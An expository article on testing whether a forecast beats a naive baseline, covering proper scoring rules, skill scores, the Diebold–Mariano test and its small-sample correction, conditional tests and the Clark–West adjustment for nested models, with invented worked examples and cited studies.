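# Testing whether a forecast beats a naive baseline: Diebold–Mariano tests, small samples and rejection at the 5 percent level

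## What does it mean for a forecast to beat a naive baseline?

Forecasters in meteorology, economics, epidemiology and business often check their methods against a naive baseline, a very simple rule such as "next month will be the same as this month" or "it rains on this date in 30 percent of years". A baseline takes almost no effort to produce, so there is little reason to use an elaborate method that does no better. The comparison requires a set of past occasions and a score, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The forecast "beats" the baseline if its average score over those occasions is better than the baseline's.

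Averages over a limited number of occasions vary by chance, so a forecast with no real advantage will sometimes beat the baseline. The usual check for this is the Diebold–Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995.

### Proper scoring rules

A forecast can be a single number ("we will sell 120 units") or probabilistic, giving a probability for an event or a probability distribution for a quantity. A scoring rule assigns a number S(P, y) to the forecast P once the outcome y has occurred. Here, a lower score is better, though part of the literature uses the opposite sign.

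Some plausible scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Suppose a probability forecast p is scored by the distance |p − y|, where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who believes rain has a 30 percent chance expects a score of 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p. This is smallest at p = 0, so her best strategy is to forecast that rain is impossible.

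A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. Let S(P, Q) be the expected score of the forecast P when the outcome follows the distribution Q, with lower scores being better. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the first attempt at such a rule to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and the first clear statement of the general condition to McCarthy in 1956.

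Brier's score for a yes-or-no event is (p − y)². If the event has true probability q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²  
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term, q(1 − q), does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only at p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. For an event with a 30 percent chance, even a forecaster who knows the exact probability will average q(1 − q) = 0.21 in the long run. A raw score therefore means little without a baseline to compare it with.

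The table lists the most common scores. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

| Score | What the forecaster states | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | probability p of an event | (p − y)² |
| Log score | probability or density f | −log f(y) |
| Continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) | cumulative distribution F | ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx |
| Quantile score | quantile r at level α | (1{y ≤ r} − α)(r − y) |
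| Squared error | mean m | (m − y)² |

The log score depends only on the probability assigned to what happened. After a 70 percent forecast of rain, the log score is 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it stays dry. The corresponding Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.49.

For any threshold x, F(x) is the forecast's probability that the outcome will be at most x. The squared term in the CRPS is therefore the Brier score for that event, and the integral adds up these scores over all thresholds. When the forecast is a single number, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) points out that this allows a direct comparison between a probabilistic forecast and a deterministic one. A bare "no change" rule is a deterministic forecast.

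The quantile score is for a forecaster who states only a quantile, such as the value that sales will stay below nine times in ten. If she states 100 and sales reach 110, her score is 0.9 × 10 = 9; if sales are 90, it is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Averaged over a fine, even grid of probability levels, the quantile score approaches half the CRPS, a link that Ziel and Berk (2019) also note in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*.

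Squared error belongs in the table, along with the condition under which it is a proper score. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that squared error is proper if forecasters report the mean of their distribution, while absolute error is proper if they report the median. Someone who reports medians but is scored on squared error may lose to a worse forecaster only because of this mismatch.

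An improper score can favour a badly overconfident forecast. Gneiting and Raftery looked at 16,015 records of 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a bell curve centred on the average of five weather-model runs, and its width was the spread of the runs times an adjustable factor. The runs were too close together, with a typical error of 3.30 millibars against a typical spread of 2.13, so a sensible factor should be above 1, perhaps near 1.55. Under four proper scores, the best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41. Under the improper "linear score", which is the forecast density at the observed value, the best factor was 0.05. That factor would make an already overconfident system forecast with near certainty.

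Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data, so requiring a proper score still leaves open which one to use. A forecast can beat a baseline on the Brier score and lose to it on the log score, so any claim that it beats the baseline should name the score. The choice of score should depend on what the forecast is for, and it is safer to make it before seeing the results.

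### Naive baselines and the skill score

The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* describes the standard baselines for a time series such as monthly demand. The historical mean forecast is the average of all past observations. The no-change forecast repeats the latest observation. The seasonal no-change forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, so the forecast for next January is last January's figure.

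Each of these is the best possible forecast for some kind of series. If demand varies randomly around a fixed level, no forecast beats the historical mean. If each value is the previous one plus an unpredictable step (a random walk), no forecast beats no change. If each value is instead the one from the same season a year earlier plus an unpredictable step, no forecast beats the seasonal rule. "Naive" therefore describes how little effort these forecasts take, not necessarily their quality. The chapter cites a finding by Morlidge that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts did not improve on no change.

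The usual baseline for a probability forecast of an event is the base rate, the share of past occasions on which the event happened. For a probability forecast of a quantity, it is the quantity's historical distribution. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of the maximum temperature in Seattle on the fourth of July, where the baseline could be a smoothed record of past fourths of July. The choice of baseline can change whether a forecast is judged to beat it.

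It is common to report the result as a skill score:

skill = (baseline's mean score − forecast's mean score) / (baseline's mean score − perfect forecast's mean score).

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, describes the skill score as a forecast's improvement over the baseline, as a proportion of the improvement a perfect forecast would make. The baseline has a skill of 0, a perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast that does worse than the baseline has negative skill. A perfect Brier score is 0, so a forecast averaging 0.168 against a baseline averaging 0.21 has a skill of 0.20.

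The skill score is easy to read, but it is generally improper even if the score inside it is proper, because the baseline's score in the denominator depends on the outcome. Suppose the baseline for a single occasion is 10 percent and a forecaster believes the true chance is 20 percent. Her Brier score is divided by only 0.01 if the event does not happen, but by 0.81 if it does, so she maximises her expected skill by stating about 0.3 percent. Gneiting and Raftery report a 1973 result of Murphy's that the benefit of this sort of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so the problem is minor for long records but may not be for short ones.

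Subtracting one score from the other avoids the defect. The score difference d on one occasion is the baseline's score minus the forecast's score, so a positive d means the forecast did better. The forecaster cannot influence the baseline's score, so taking the difference does not change her best strategy. Tests of forecasts against baselines use these differences. Both scores must come from the same occasions, since some days, places and seasons are easier to forecast than others.

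### Observed and expected differences

The evaluation sample consists of the n occasions on which both forecasts are scored, none of which should have been used to build the forecasts. The observed advantage is the mean of the n score differences, and it describes only those occasions. The expected score difference is the average over an unlimited run of occasions of the same kind, which nobody can observe. The claim that a forecast "is better" than the no-change forecast, rather than that it "did better last year", is about the expected difference.

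A model can beat another on a short run of data and still be worse on average over many forecasts. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Ecological Forecasts*, Simonis, White and Ernest compared three models for counts of desert pocket mice, trapped every four weeks since 1977 on a plot in Arizona. They made forecasts from 200 successive starting points, looking up to 12 counts ahead each time, and a seasonal model had the best average score. On the final 12 counts, a simpler model without seasons scored best. That model tended to forecast too few mice, and its bias happened to suit the data in those months.

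The null hypothesis of the Diebold–Mariano test is that the expected score difference between the forecast and the baseline is zero, so neither scores better in the long run. The two may still differ on every occasion, as long as the gains and losses cancel on average. The test compares the observed mean difference with a measure of how much it would vary by chance, and rejects the null hypothesis if the mean is too far from zero. After a rejection, the sign of the mean shows which forecast to prefer.

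### The vocabulary of testing

A coin makes the terms concrete. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and ten tosses give nine heads.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses with probability 11/1024, or 1.1 percent, which is the p-value for nine heads in a one-sided test, where only departures in one direction count. A two-sided test also counts nine or more tails as equally extreme, which doubles the p-value to 2.1 percent. For forecasts, the one-sided question is whether the forecast is better than the baseline, and the two-sided question is whether either is better than the other. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, reject the common advice always to use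 two-sided tests, since some practical questions concern only one direction. The choice has to be made before seeing the data, because picking the direction to match the observed result halves the p-value without adding any evidence.

The significance level is the cutoff that the analyst fixes in advance, often 5 percent by convention. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value computed from the data is at or below this cutoff.

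The size of a test is how often it rejects when the null hypothesis is true. A 5 percent test should have a size of 5 percent, but it may not. With ten coin tosses, a two-sided 5 percent test can reject only at zero, one, nine or ten heads, because including two and eight would raise the total to nearly 11 percent. Its true size is therefore 2.1 percent. Tests on score differences can instead reject too often.

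Power is how often the test rejects when the null hypothesis is false by some stated amount. If the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, ten tosses produce one of the four rejecting results only about 15 percent of the time, so the test usually misses even this large bias. A failure to reject is weak evidence that a coin is fair, or that a forecast is no better than its baseline, unless the power was high.

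People misinterpret these terms very often, including people who teach them. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found misinterpretations in every group. A frequent mistake is to treat the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.04 does not mean there is a 4 percent chance that the forecast is no better than the baseline, because the p-value is calculated by assuming that there is no difference between them.

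Another mistake is to treat a small p-value as evidence of a large improvement. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn in the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough, and that large effects may produce unimpressive p-values in small samples. Evaluating monthly forecasts one year at a time gives small samples, with only 12 forecasts in each.

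### Twelve months of score differences

Suppose that a forecaster issues one forecast a month for a year, and that an evaluator scores each against a naive baseline. The twelve score differences, in order, are:

0.30, −0.10, 0.25, 0.05, −0.20, 0.40, 0.10, −0.05, 0.35, −0.15, 0.20, 0.05

The numbers are invented, but a year of real ones could easily look like this. The forecast beat the baseline in 8 of the 12 months. Its gains in those months add up to 1.70 and its losses in the other four to 0.50, for a net gain of 1.20, or a mean difference of 0.10 per month.

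This looks like a decent year. The forecast's losses to the baseline were fewer and smaller than its gains, and no single month accounts for the result, since the mean is still 0.07 without the best one. Without the best three, however, the mean falls to under 0.02, and the monthly values range from −0.20 to 0.40, a spread several times the size of the mean. A forecast with no real advantage over its baseline might have had a year like this by luck. To judge that, the Diebold–Mariano test compares the mean of 0.10 with the scatter of the monthly differences. Counting wins is not enough because the count ignores how large they were.

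## How does the Diebold–Mariano test work?

Diebold and Mariano published their test in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). It uses only the series of score differences, so an analyst can run it without knowing how either forecast was made. The test statistic is the mean score difference divided by an estimate of its standard error, as in an ordinary t-test. However, score differences from neighbouring occasions may be correlated, which changes the standard error.

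### The mean and its standard error

Let d₁, …, dₙ be the score differences and d̄ their mean. If the differences are uncorrelated and each has variance γ₀, the variance of d̄ is γ₀/n.

If they are related, their covariances matter too. Let γⱼ be the covariance between two score differences that lie j occasions apart, also called the autocovariance at lag j. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its terms. A series of n differences contains n − j pairs that lie j occasions apart, and each pair counts twice, so

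variance of d̄ = (1/n) × [γ₀ + 2(1 − 1/n)γ₁ + 2(1 − 2/n)γ₂ + …].

In a long series, the factors (1 − j/n) are close to 1 at every lag where the autocovariance still matters. Dropping them leaves the long-run variance,

LRV = γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …,

and the Diebold–Mariano statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(estimated LRV / n).

Positive autocovariances raise the long-run variance and pull the statistic towards zero. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) calls them typical of macroeconomic studies. Five good months in a row are weaker evidence if good months tend to follow one another, because the run may come from a single piece of luck.

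Diebold and Lopez (1995) point out in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* that even weak dependence can matter a lot, because the autocovariances accumulate. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 at the first five lags and zero after that. The long-run variance is then 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.2 = 3 times γ₀, and the standard error is 1.73 times what it would be for uncorrelated differences. A test statistic of 2.5 calculated without allowing for the dependence should have been 1.44.

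If the expected score difference is zero, the statistic's distribution approaches the standard normal as n grows. A two-sided 5 percent test therefore rejects when the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96, and a one-sided test in the forecast's favour rejects when it is above 1.645.

The sign of the statistic depends on the order of subtraction, and many papers use the opposite order. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compares two kinds of neural network with a no-change forecast of the S&P 500 stock index over 966 trading days. The statistics are +1.35 and +1.15, but the paper subtracts the no-change forecast's squared error from the network's, so the positive signs mean that the no-change forecast did better. Neither statistic reaches 1.96, which the paper attributes to low power rather than equal accuracy.

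### Why forecasts made further ahead overlap

The long-run variance is an infinite sum of autocovariances, and n observations are too few to estimate even n of them reliably. The 1995 paper therefore cuts off the sum at a lag that depends on the forecast horizon.

Suppose a price follows a random walk and a no-change forecast looks two months ahead. The error of the forecast made in January for March is the sum of February's and March's price steps. The error of the forecast made in February for April is the sum of March's and April's steps. Both errors include March's step, so they are correlated even though the steps are independent. The error of the forecast made in March for May is the sum of April's and May's steps, so it shares no step with the error of the January forecast.

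Diebold and Lopez give the general version. The error of the best linear forecast made at time t for h steps ahead is

e = εₜ₊ₕ + b₁εₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + … + bₕ₋₁εₜ₊₁,

where each ε is the unpredictable shock of one period and the b's are fixed numbers. Two such errors from forecasts made j periods apart share h − j shocks, and none once j reaches h. Diebold and Mariano therefore estimate the long-run variance by

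γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + … + γ̂ₕ₋₁),

where γ̂ⱼ is the sum of (dₜ − d̄)(dₜ₋ⱼ − d̄) over all pairs j occasions apart, divided by n. For forecasts one step ahead, only the ordinary variance γ̂₀ remains.

A step is the interval between one outcome and the next. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) has annual outcomes and eight forecast horizons, four of them shorter than a year. The rule gives lag zero for those four, because one year's outcome is known before the next forecast at the same horizon is due, and lag one for the other four.

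The h − 1 rule follows from a property of the best possible forecasts, and a naive baseline usually isn't one. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a paper on software for these tests, list several reasons why dependence can last beyond lag h − 1: poor forecasts, wrongly specified models and errors in estimated parameters. Large errors can also cluster, as they do in financial markets, which makes the score differences stay related for longer. But Diebold and Lopez note that the two forecasts' errors may share the same dependence, which can cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Lerch and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail but still consider it reasonable in practice. An analyst can check the correlations of the score differences at longer lags. Later papers have proposed other estimators of the long-run variance, and the choice between them matters most in short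 samples.

### The twelve months, worked through

Suppose each forecast in the year of invented score differences was made one month ahead, so γ̂₀ is the only autocovariance needed. The twelve differences have a mean of 0.10, and their squared deviations from it sum to 0.445, so their variance is 0.445/12 = 0.0371. The standard error of the mean is √(0.0371/12) = 0.0556, and the statistic is 0.10/0.0556 = 1.80.

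That is above the one-sided cutoff of 1.645 and below the two-sided cutoff of 1.96, so only a one-sided test rejects the null hypothesis.

But the normal distribution describes the statistic only in a long series. With just twelve months, the test rejects too easily, for two reasons. First, the variance estimate tends to be too small, because the twelve differences lie closer to their own mean than to the unknown expected value. For one-step forecasts with uncorrelated differences, the estimate averages (n − 1)/n of the true variance, here 11/12. Second, the estimate varies by chance, so extreme values of the statistic are more common than the normal distribution implies.

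Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a remedy for both. Their corrected statistic is

DM* = DM × √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n],

and the analyst compares it with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has thicker tails than the normal. With h = 1, the factor is √((n − 1)/n), and the result is exactly the ordinary t statistic. For the twelve months, it is 1.80 × √(11/12) = 1.72.

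| Version | Statistic | One-sided cutoff | One-sided p-value | Two-sided cutoff | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 test, normal distribution | 1.80 | 1.645 | 3.6% | 1.96 | 7.2% |
| Corrected test, t distribution | 1.72 | 1.80 | 5.6% | 2.20 | 11.3% |

The corrected test does not reject at the 5 percent level, either one-sided or two-sided, while the uncorrected test rejects only one-sided. The corrected test's one-sided cutoff of 1.80 equals the uncorrected statistic by coincidence. With so few months, the corrected test is the better guide, though even the t distribution is exact only if the differences are independent and normally distributed. The correction raises the one-sided p-value by only two percentage points, from below 5 percent to above it.

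The size of the correction depends on the length of the record and the forecast horizon. The table gives the factor that multiplies the statistic.

| Evaluation sample | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 12 | 0.957 | 0.874 | 0.791 | 0.540 | 0 |
| n = 40 | 0.987 | 0.962 | 0.937 | 0.862 | 0.712 |
| n = 120 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.954 | 0.904 |

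For one-step forecasts, the factor soon stops mattering as the sample grows. Shin and Schor compare professional forecasters' estimates of US output growth in the current quarter with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The statistic is 2.79 before the correction and 2.76 after it. Both versions reject, although several tests with other variance estimators do not. At longer horizons, the factor matters even in fairly long records. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) applies the correction to samples of 204 to 208 observations when it compares machine-learning forecasts with those of the Phillips curve, an equation linking inflation to unemployment. The zero in the table means that the test cannot be used with only twelve monthly year-ahead forecasts.

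The cut-off rule can also produce a negative variance estimate, which leaves the statistic undefined. If the same twelve differences came from forecasts two months ahead, the estimate would include the autocovariance at lag one, which is −0.0235 because good and bad months tend to alternate. The estimated long-run variance would then be 0.0371 − 2 × 0.0235 ≈ −0.01. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens often when the horizon is long and the sample is short.

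The 1995 paper also offered tests that do not rely on a long series. The sign test counts the wins. If each month were equally likely to be a win or a loss, eight or more wins out of twelve would occur 19 percent of the time. The signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the wins, so larger wins count for more. On the twelve months its one-sided p-value is 7.2 percent, close to that of the corrected test. Both tests assume independent differences, and neither has quite the same null hypothesis as the main test. The sign test concerns the median difference, which can be zero when the mean is not. The signed-rank test assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero, in which case the median and the mean coincide.

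### What the test assumes

The test's assumptions apply to the score differences, not to the forecasts or the outcomes. According to *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024), the differences must be stationary (their expected value and finite variance stay the same over time) and weakly dependent (differences far apart in time are almost unrelated), and their average must follow a central limit theorem. Their long-run variance must also be positive, a condition that can fail if the forecast and the baseline become nearly identical.

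A stable mean is a strong requirement for a record that covers several years, because a forecaster may improve with experience, or a no-change rule may do well in calm years and badly in turbulent ones. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, study the case where the expected difference drifts but averages zero over the whole period, and propose a modified test for it. If a forecast is better by 0.3 in the first half of a record and worse by 0.3 in the second, its average advantage is zero, but the shift adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the estimated variance. The standard error is then too large because the analyst has treated a lasting change as random noise.

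The assumption of finite variance can also fail if a few enormous errors dominate the record. Even in ordinary data, a large gain can lower the statistic, because large gains raise the variance just as large losses do. If the best of the twelve months had brought a gain of 2.00 instead of 0.40, the mean would rise from 0.10 to 0.23, but the uncorrected statistic would fall from 1.80 to 1.45.

The test makes few assumptions, which explains much of its popularity. Diebold and Mariano stress in the abstract of their 1995 paper that the loss need not be squared error or even treat errors in the two directions alike. The forecast errors may be biased, far from normally distributed and correlated over time. Lerch and colleagues write the same statistic for probability forecasts by replacing the loss with any proper scoring rule.

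The two forecasts' errors may also be correlated with each other, and they usually are, because an unexpected event tends to throw off both forecasts. Suppose each forecast's score has a variance of 1 and the correlation between the scores is 0.9. The variance of their difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. An analyst who treated the scores as two unrelated samples would use a variance of 2, which would make the standard error more than three times as large as it should be.

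The Diebold–Mariano test allows biased or otherwise poor forecasts, but the argument for stopping at lag h − 1 when estimating the long-run variance assumes optimal forecasts. The test remains valid for poor forecasts as long as the variance estimate captures the dependence in the loss differential.

### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), Diebold complained that much of the later literature used the test to compare models, although he and Mariano had designed it to compare forecasts.

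In the first use, the forecasts already exist. For example, an analyst may want to know whether the inflation forecasts a central bank has published for twenty years were better than a forecast of no change. The analyst doesn't need to know how the bank produced them, because the test relies only on the assumptions about the score differences.

In the second use, an economist has two models and one set of past data. She fits both models to the early part, uses them to forecast the later part, and runs the test on those forecasts. Economists call this a pseudo-out-of-sample comparison, because she already had the later data when she began. Diebold argues that if the question is which model describes the data better, methods that use the whole sample are simpler and more convincing. Holding back part of the data wastes information, and it offers less protection than many people suppose against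 a model that fits chance patterns in past data. He still thinks such comparisons are useful for showing how models would have performed in particular historical episodes.

Giacomini and White's *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2006) evaluates the whole forecasting method, which includes the model, the way its parameters are estimated and the amount of past data used. The whole method matters to someone who must issue a forecast next month, because a good model with badly estimated parameters can forecast worse than a crude one. On this view, the out-of-sample exercise is worthwhile because it imitates the forecaster's real situation. The disagreement with Diebold is therefore largely about which question to answer. His advice is sound for learning which model is closer to the truth, but an analyst who wants to know whether a procedure, with all its estimation error, would have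 beaten a no-change forecast needs forecasts made the way the procedure would make them.

### Average accuracy and accuracy given current information

Giacomini and White also changed the null hypothesis. The Diebold–Mariano null concerns only the average over all occasions. Their conditional null is that the expected difference is zero on every occasion, given everything known when the forecasts were made:

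E[dₜ₊₁ | information at time t] = 0 for every t.

Suppose a sales forecast beats the no-change rule by 0.30 in months that follow a promotion and loses to it by 0.30 in all other months, and half of the months follow a promotion. The average difference is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano null is true. But the conditional null is false, because a manager who knows whether a promotion has just run can tell which forecast is likely to do better.

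To test the conditional null, the analyst picks quantities known at time t that might predict the next score difference. If the null is true, the product of any such quantity and the next difference has an expected value of zero. The test rejects the null if the averages of these products are too far from zero, based on a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each quantity. If the only quantity is the constant 1, the product is the score difference, and the test again compares average accuracy.

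Giacomini and White warn that a test that omits the relevant quantity may have no power, and that adding many irrelevant ones weakens it. In simulations with monthly US inflation data, their test rejected a true null hypothesis slightly less often than its nominal 10 percent. It detected a correlation of 0.15 to 0.2 between successive differences more than half of the time, but that was with several hundred months of data.

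The invented year shows what happens with fewer. The natural candidates are the constant and the latest score difference, since good and bad months seem to alternate. A regression on the eleven pairs of successive months gives

predicted next difference = 0.148 − 0.637 × latest difference.

Giacomini and White suggest using such a regression to choose the next forecast. Here the rule would favour the baseline after any month in which the forecast had gained more than 0.23. It would have chosen the baseline after June's gain of 0.40, which would have been wrong because the forecast beat the baseline again in July. The chi-squared statistic is 3.08, well below the 5 percent cutoff of 5.99. A simpler version of the test, which assumes constant variance in the differences, gives 5.86. Neither version rejects, but the gap between the two statistics suggests that eleven pairs are too few to settle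 much.

The conditional null is also much harder to satisfy than it looks. For squared error, with f as the forecast and g as the baseline, the score difference is

(y − g)² − (y − f)² = (f − g)(2y − f − g).

Both forecasts are known in advance, so the expected value is zero only if f = g or if the expected outcome is exactly halfway between them. Zhu and Timmermann (2020) object that this is a strange requirement. If both forecasts contain estimation errors, the expected outcome has to shift with those errors to stay halfway between the forecasts. There is no reason it should, so the conditional null will almost never be exactly true for two different forecasts. The average null is less demanding, since the outcome may be nearer to f in some months and nearer to g in others as long as the squared errors balance in the long run.

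Rejecting the conditional null is therefore not surprising in itself, and it does not show that the forecast is better than the baseline. A rejection is useful if it identifies something known in advance that predicts when the forecast will beat the baseline. Testing whether the forecast beats the no-change baseline on average requires the original null hypothesis.

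## Does it matter which baseline is used and how it was estimated?

The same forecast can beat one baseline convincingly and fail to beat another. One example is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. Its participants forecast US output growth for the current quarter and each of the next four. In 2010 Stark compared the survey's median forecasts for 1985–2007 with three baselines, and Shin and Schor have replicated his results.

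One baseline forecasts no change. The other two are autoregressions, equations that predict growth from its own recent values. The indirect version fits one equation for the next quarter and feeds its forecasts back in to predict later quarters. The direct version fits a separate equation for each horizon. The table gives the survey's root mean squared error divided by the baseline's, so a ratio below 1 means the survey was more accurate. The two-sided p-value of a Diebold–Mariano test is in parentheses. The outcomes are the first published growth figures for 90 quarters.

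| Quarters ahead | Against no change | Against indirect autoregression | Against direct autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current quarter) | 0.681 (<0.001) | 0.806 (0.020) | 0.806 (0.020) |
| 1 | 0.771 (0.001) | 0.925 (0.443) | 0.933 (0.483) |
| 2 | 0.782 (0.016) | 0.986 (0.863) | 0.985 (0.861) |
| 3 | 0.770 (0.025) | 0.994 (0.911) | 0.993 (0.890) |
| 4 | 0.736 (0.004) | 0.981 (0.711) | 0.948 (0.287) |

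The survey beat the no-change forecast at every horizon, but it beat the autoregressions significantly only for the current quarter. Four quarters ahead, its skill score for squared error is 1 − 0.736² = 0.46 against no change and 1 − 0.981² = 0.04 against the indirect autoregression. Even the current-quarter result is fragile, because the p-value against both autoregressions rises from 0.020 to 0.070 with the growth figures published one quarter later.

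A no-change forecast is a weak baseline for growth rates. Suppose growth varied independently around a fixed average with variance σ². The error of a no-change forecast would be the difference between two independent values, so its variance would be 2σ², while always forecasting the average would give an error variance of σ². The root mean squared error of the average forecast would therefore be √(1/2) ≈ 0.71 times that of the no-change forecast. From the next quarter onwards, the survey's ratios against no change are between 0.74 and 0.78. The calculation is rough because real growth has some persistence, but it suggests that most of the survey's success against no change at these horizons required little more than knowing the average.

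### When the baseline is a special case of the model

Unlike surveys, many forecasts come from a statistical model, and the baseline is often the same model with some of its parameters set to zero. Economists call such a baseline nested. For example, the historical average is nested in an equation that predicts growth from its average and an index of economic activity.

A small example shows what nesting does to the test. Suppose a price changes each month by a fixed trend μ plus an unpredictable shock with variance σ². The baseline forecasts a change of zero. The model forecasts the average change over the last m months, which estimates μ with an error variance of σ²/m. The expected squared errors are

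baseline: σ² + μ²  
model: σ² + σ²/m,

so the expected score difference is μ² − σ²/m.

If the trend is zero, the baseline is right and the model only adds noise by estimating a trend, so the expected difference is −σ²/m. With 60 months of data, the model's expected squared error is 1.7 percent higher than the baseline's, and each further unnecessary parameter adds roughly the same amount.

The Diebold–Mariano statistic is therefore centred below zero, even though the model and the baseline are identical at the true parameters. For one-step forecasts in this example, the centre is near −½√(n/m). With n = 240 forecasts and a window of m = 60 months, it is about −1, while a one-sided test rejects equal accuracy in the model's favour only if the statistic exceeds +1.645. If the window stays at 60 months, adding forecasts moves the centre further below zero.

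The statistic also stops following a normal distribution. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, explain that if the baseline is true, the two models' forecasts coincide at the true parameters, so every score difference at those parameters is zero, and so is the long-run variance. The observed differences therefore come only from estimation noise, whose distribution depends on the number of extra parameters, the ratio of forecasts to estimation data and how the analyst updates the estimates. They have tabulated cutoffs for the simpler cases and use simulation for the others.

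### The Clark–West adjustment

Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a simpler remedy for squared error. Let f be the model's forecast, g the baseline's and y the outcome. The ordinary score difference is d = (y − g)² − (y − f)². Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, add the squared gap between the forecasts:

adjusted d = (y − g)² − (y − f)² + (f − g)².

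Expanding the squares shows why this works:

d = 2(y − g)(f − g) − (f − g)².

If the baseline is true, its error y − g is unpredictable, so it is unrelated to the gap f − g, which the forecaster knows in advance. The first term, 2(y − g)(f − g), then averages about zero. The second term, the penalty for estimation noise, is always negative. The adjustment cancels the second term and leaves the first, which is positive on average only if the model tends to depart from the baseline in the right direction.

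Suppose the baseline forecasts no change, the model forecasts +0.3, and the outcome is equally likely to be +0.2 or −0.2. The ordinary difference, the baseline's squared error minus the model's, is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 if the outcome is +0.2 and 0.04 − 0.25 = −0.21 if it is −0.2, an average of −0.09. The adjusted differences are +0.12 and −0.12, which average zero.

For a one-sided 5 percent test, the analyst divides the mean adjusted difference by its standard error and rejects if the result exceeds 1.645. The test is one-sided because the question is whether the larger model adds anything. The adjusted statistic is only approximately normal in most cases, but Clark and West compared the usual cutoffs with tables of its distribution for up to 20 extra parameters. For one-step forecasts with a constant shock variance, the 1.645 cutoff gave a true size between about 1 and 5 percent in nearly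 every case.

Their simulations used 48 settings modelled on monthly stock returns and quarterly output growth. When the baseline was true, the median rejection rate of the 5 percent test was 0.3 percent without the adjustment and 4.1 percent with it. In one setting where the larger model's true error was about 5 percent lower than the baseline's, with 360 forecasts from a 120-month window, a 10 percent test rejected the baseline in favour of the larger model 3.1 percent of the time without the adjustment and 19 percent with it. The adjusted test is much better but still usually misses an improvement of that size.

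The adjusted mean is not an estimate of the gain in accuracy. If the model is right and its parameters are known, the expected ordinary difference is the average of (f − g)², and the expected adjusted difference is twice that. The correction also works only for squared error, not for a log score or a quantile score.

### Two meanings of "equally accurate"

The Clark–West test can favour a model whose forecasts were worse. Clark and West compared an autoregression for US output growth with a larger model that added an index of economic activity, using 80 quarterly forecasts for 1985–2004 and estimates from a moving window of past data. The larger model forecast slightly worse, with a mean squared error of 3.93 against 3.89 for the autoregression. But the test subtracts an adjustment from the larger model's error, in this case about a quarter of it, and the adjusted statistic was 2.07, which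 rejects the null hypothesis. Clark and West read this as strong evidence that the index helps to predict growth.

Both statements can be true because they concern different null hypotheses. The Clark–West null is that the two models are equally accurate at their true parameters, which in the price example means μ = 0. The other null is that the forecasts are equally accurate with estimation error included, which in the example means μ² = σ²/m.

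If the true trend is 0.1σ, the first null is false however long the window is. With a 60-month window, the expected score difference is 0.01σ² − 0.0167σ², which is negative, so the no-change forecast is better. With 240 months, the difference is 0.01σ² − 0.0042σ², which is positive, so the model is better. The two forecasts break even at 100 months.

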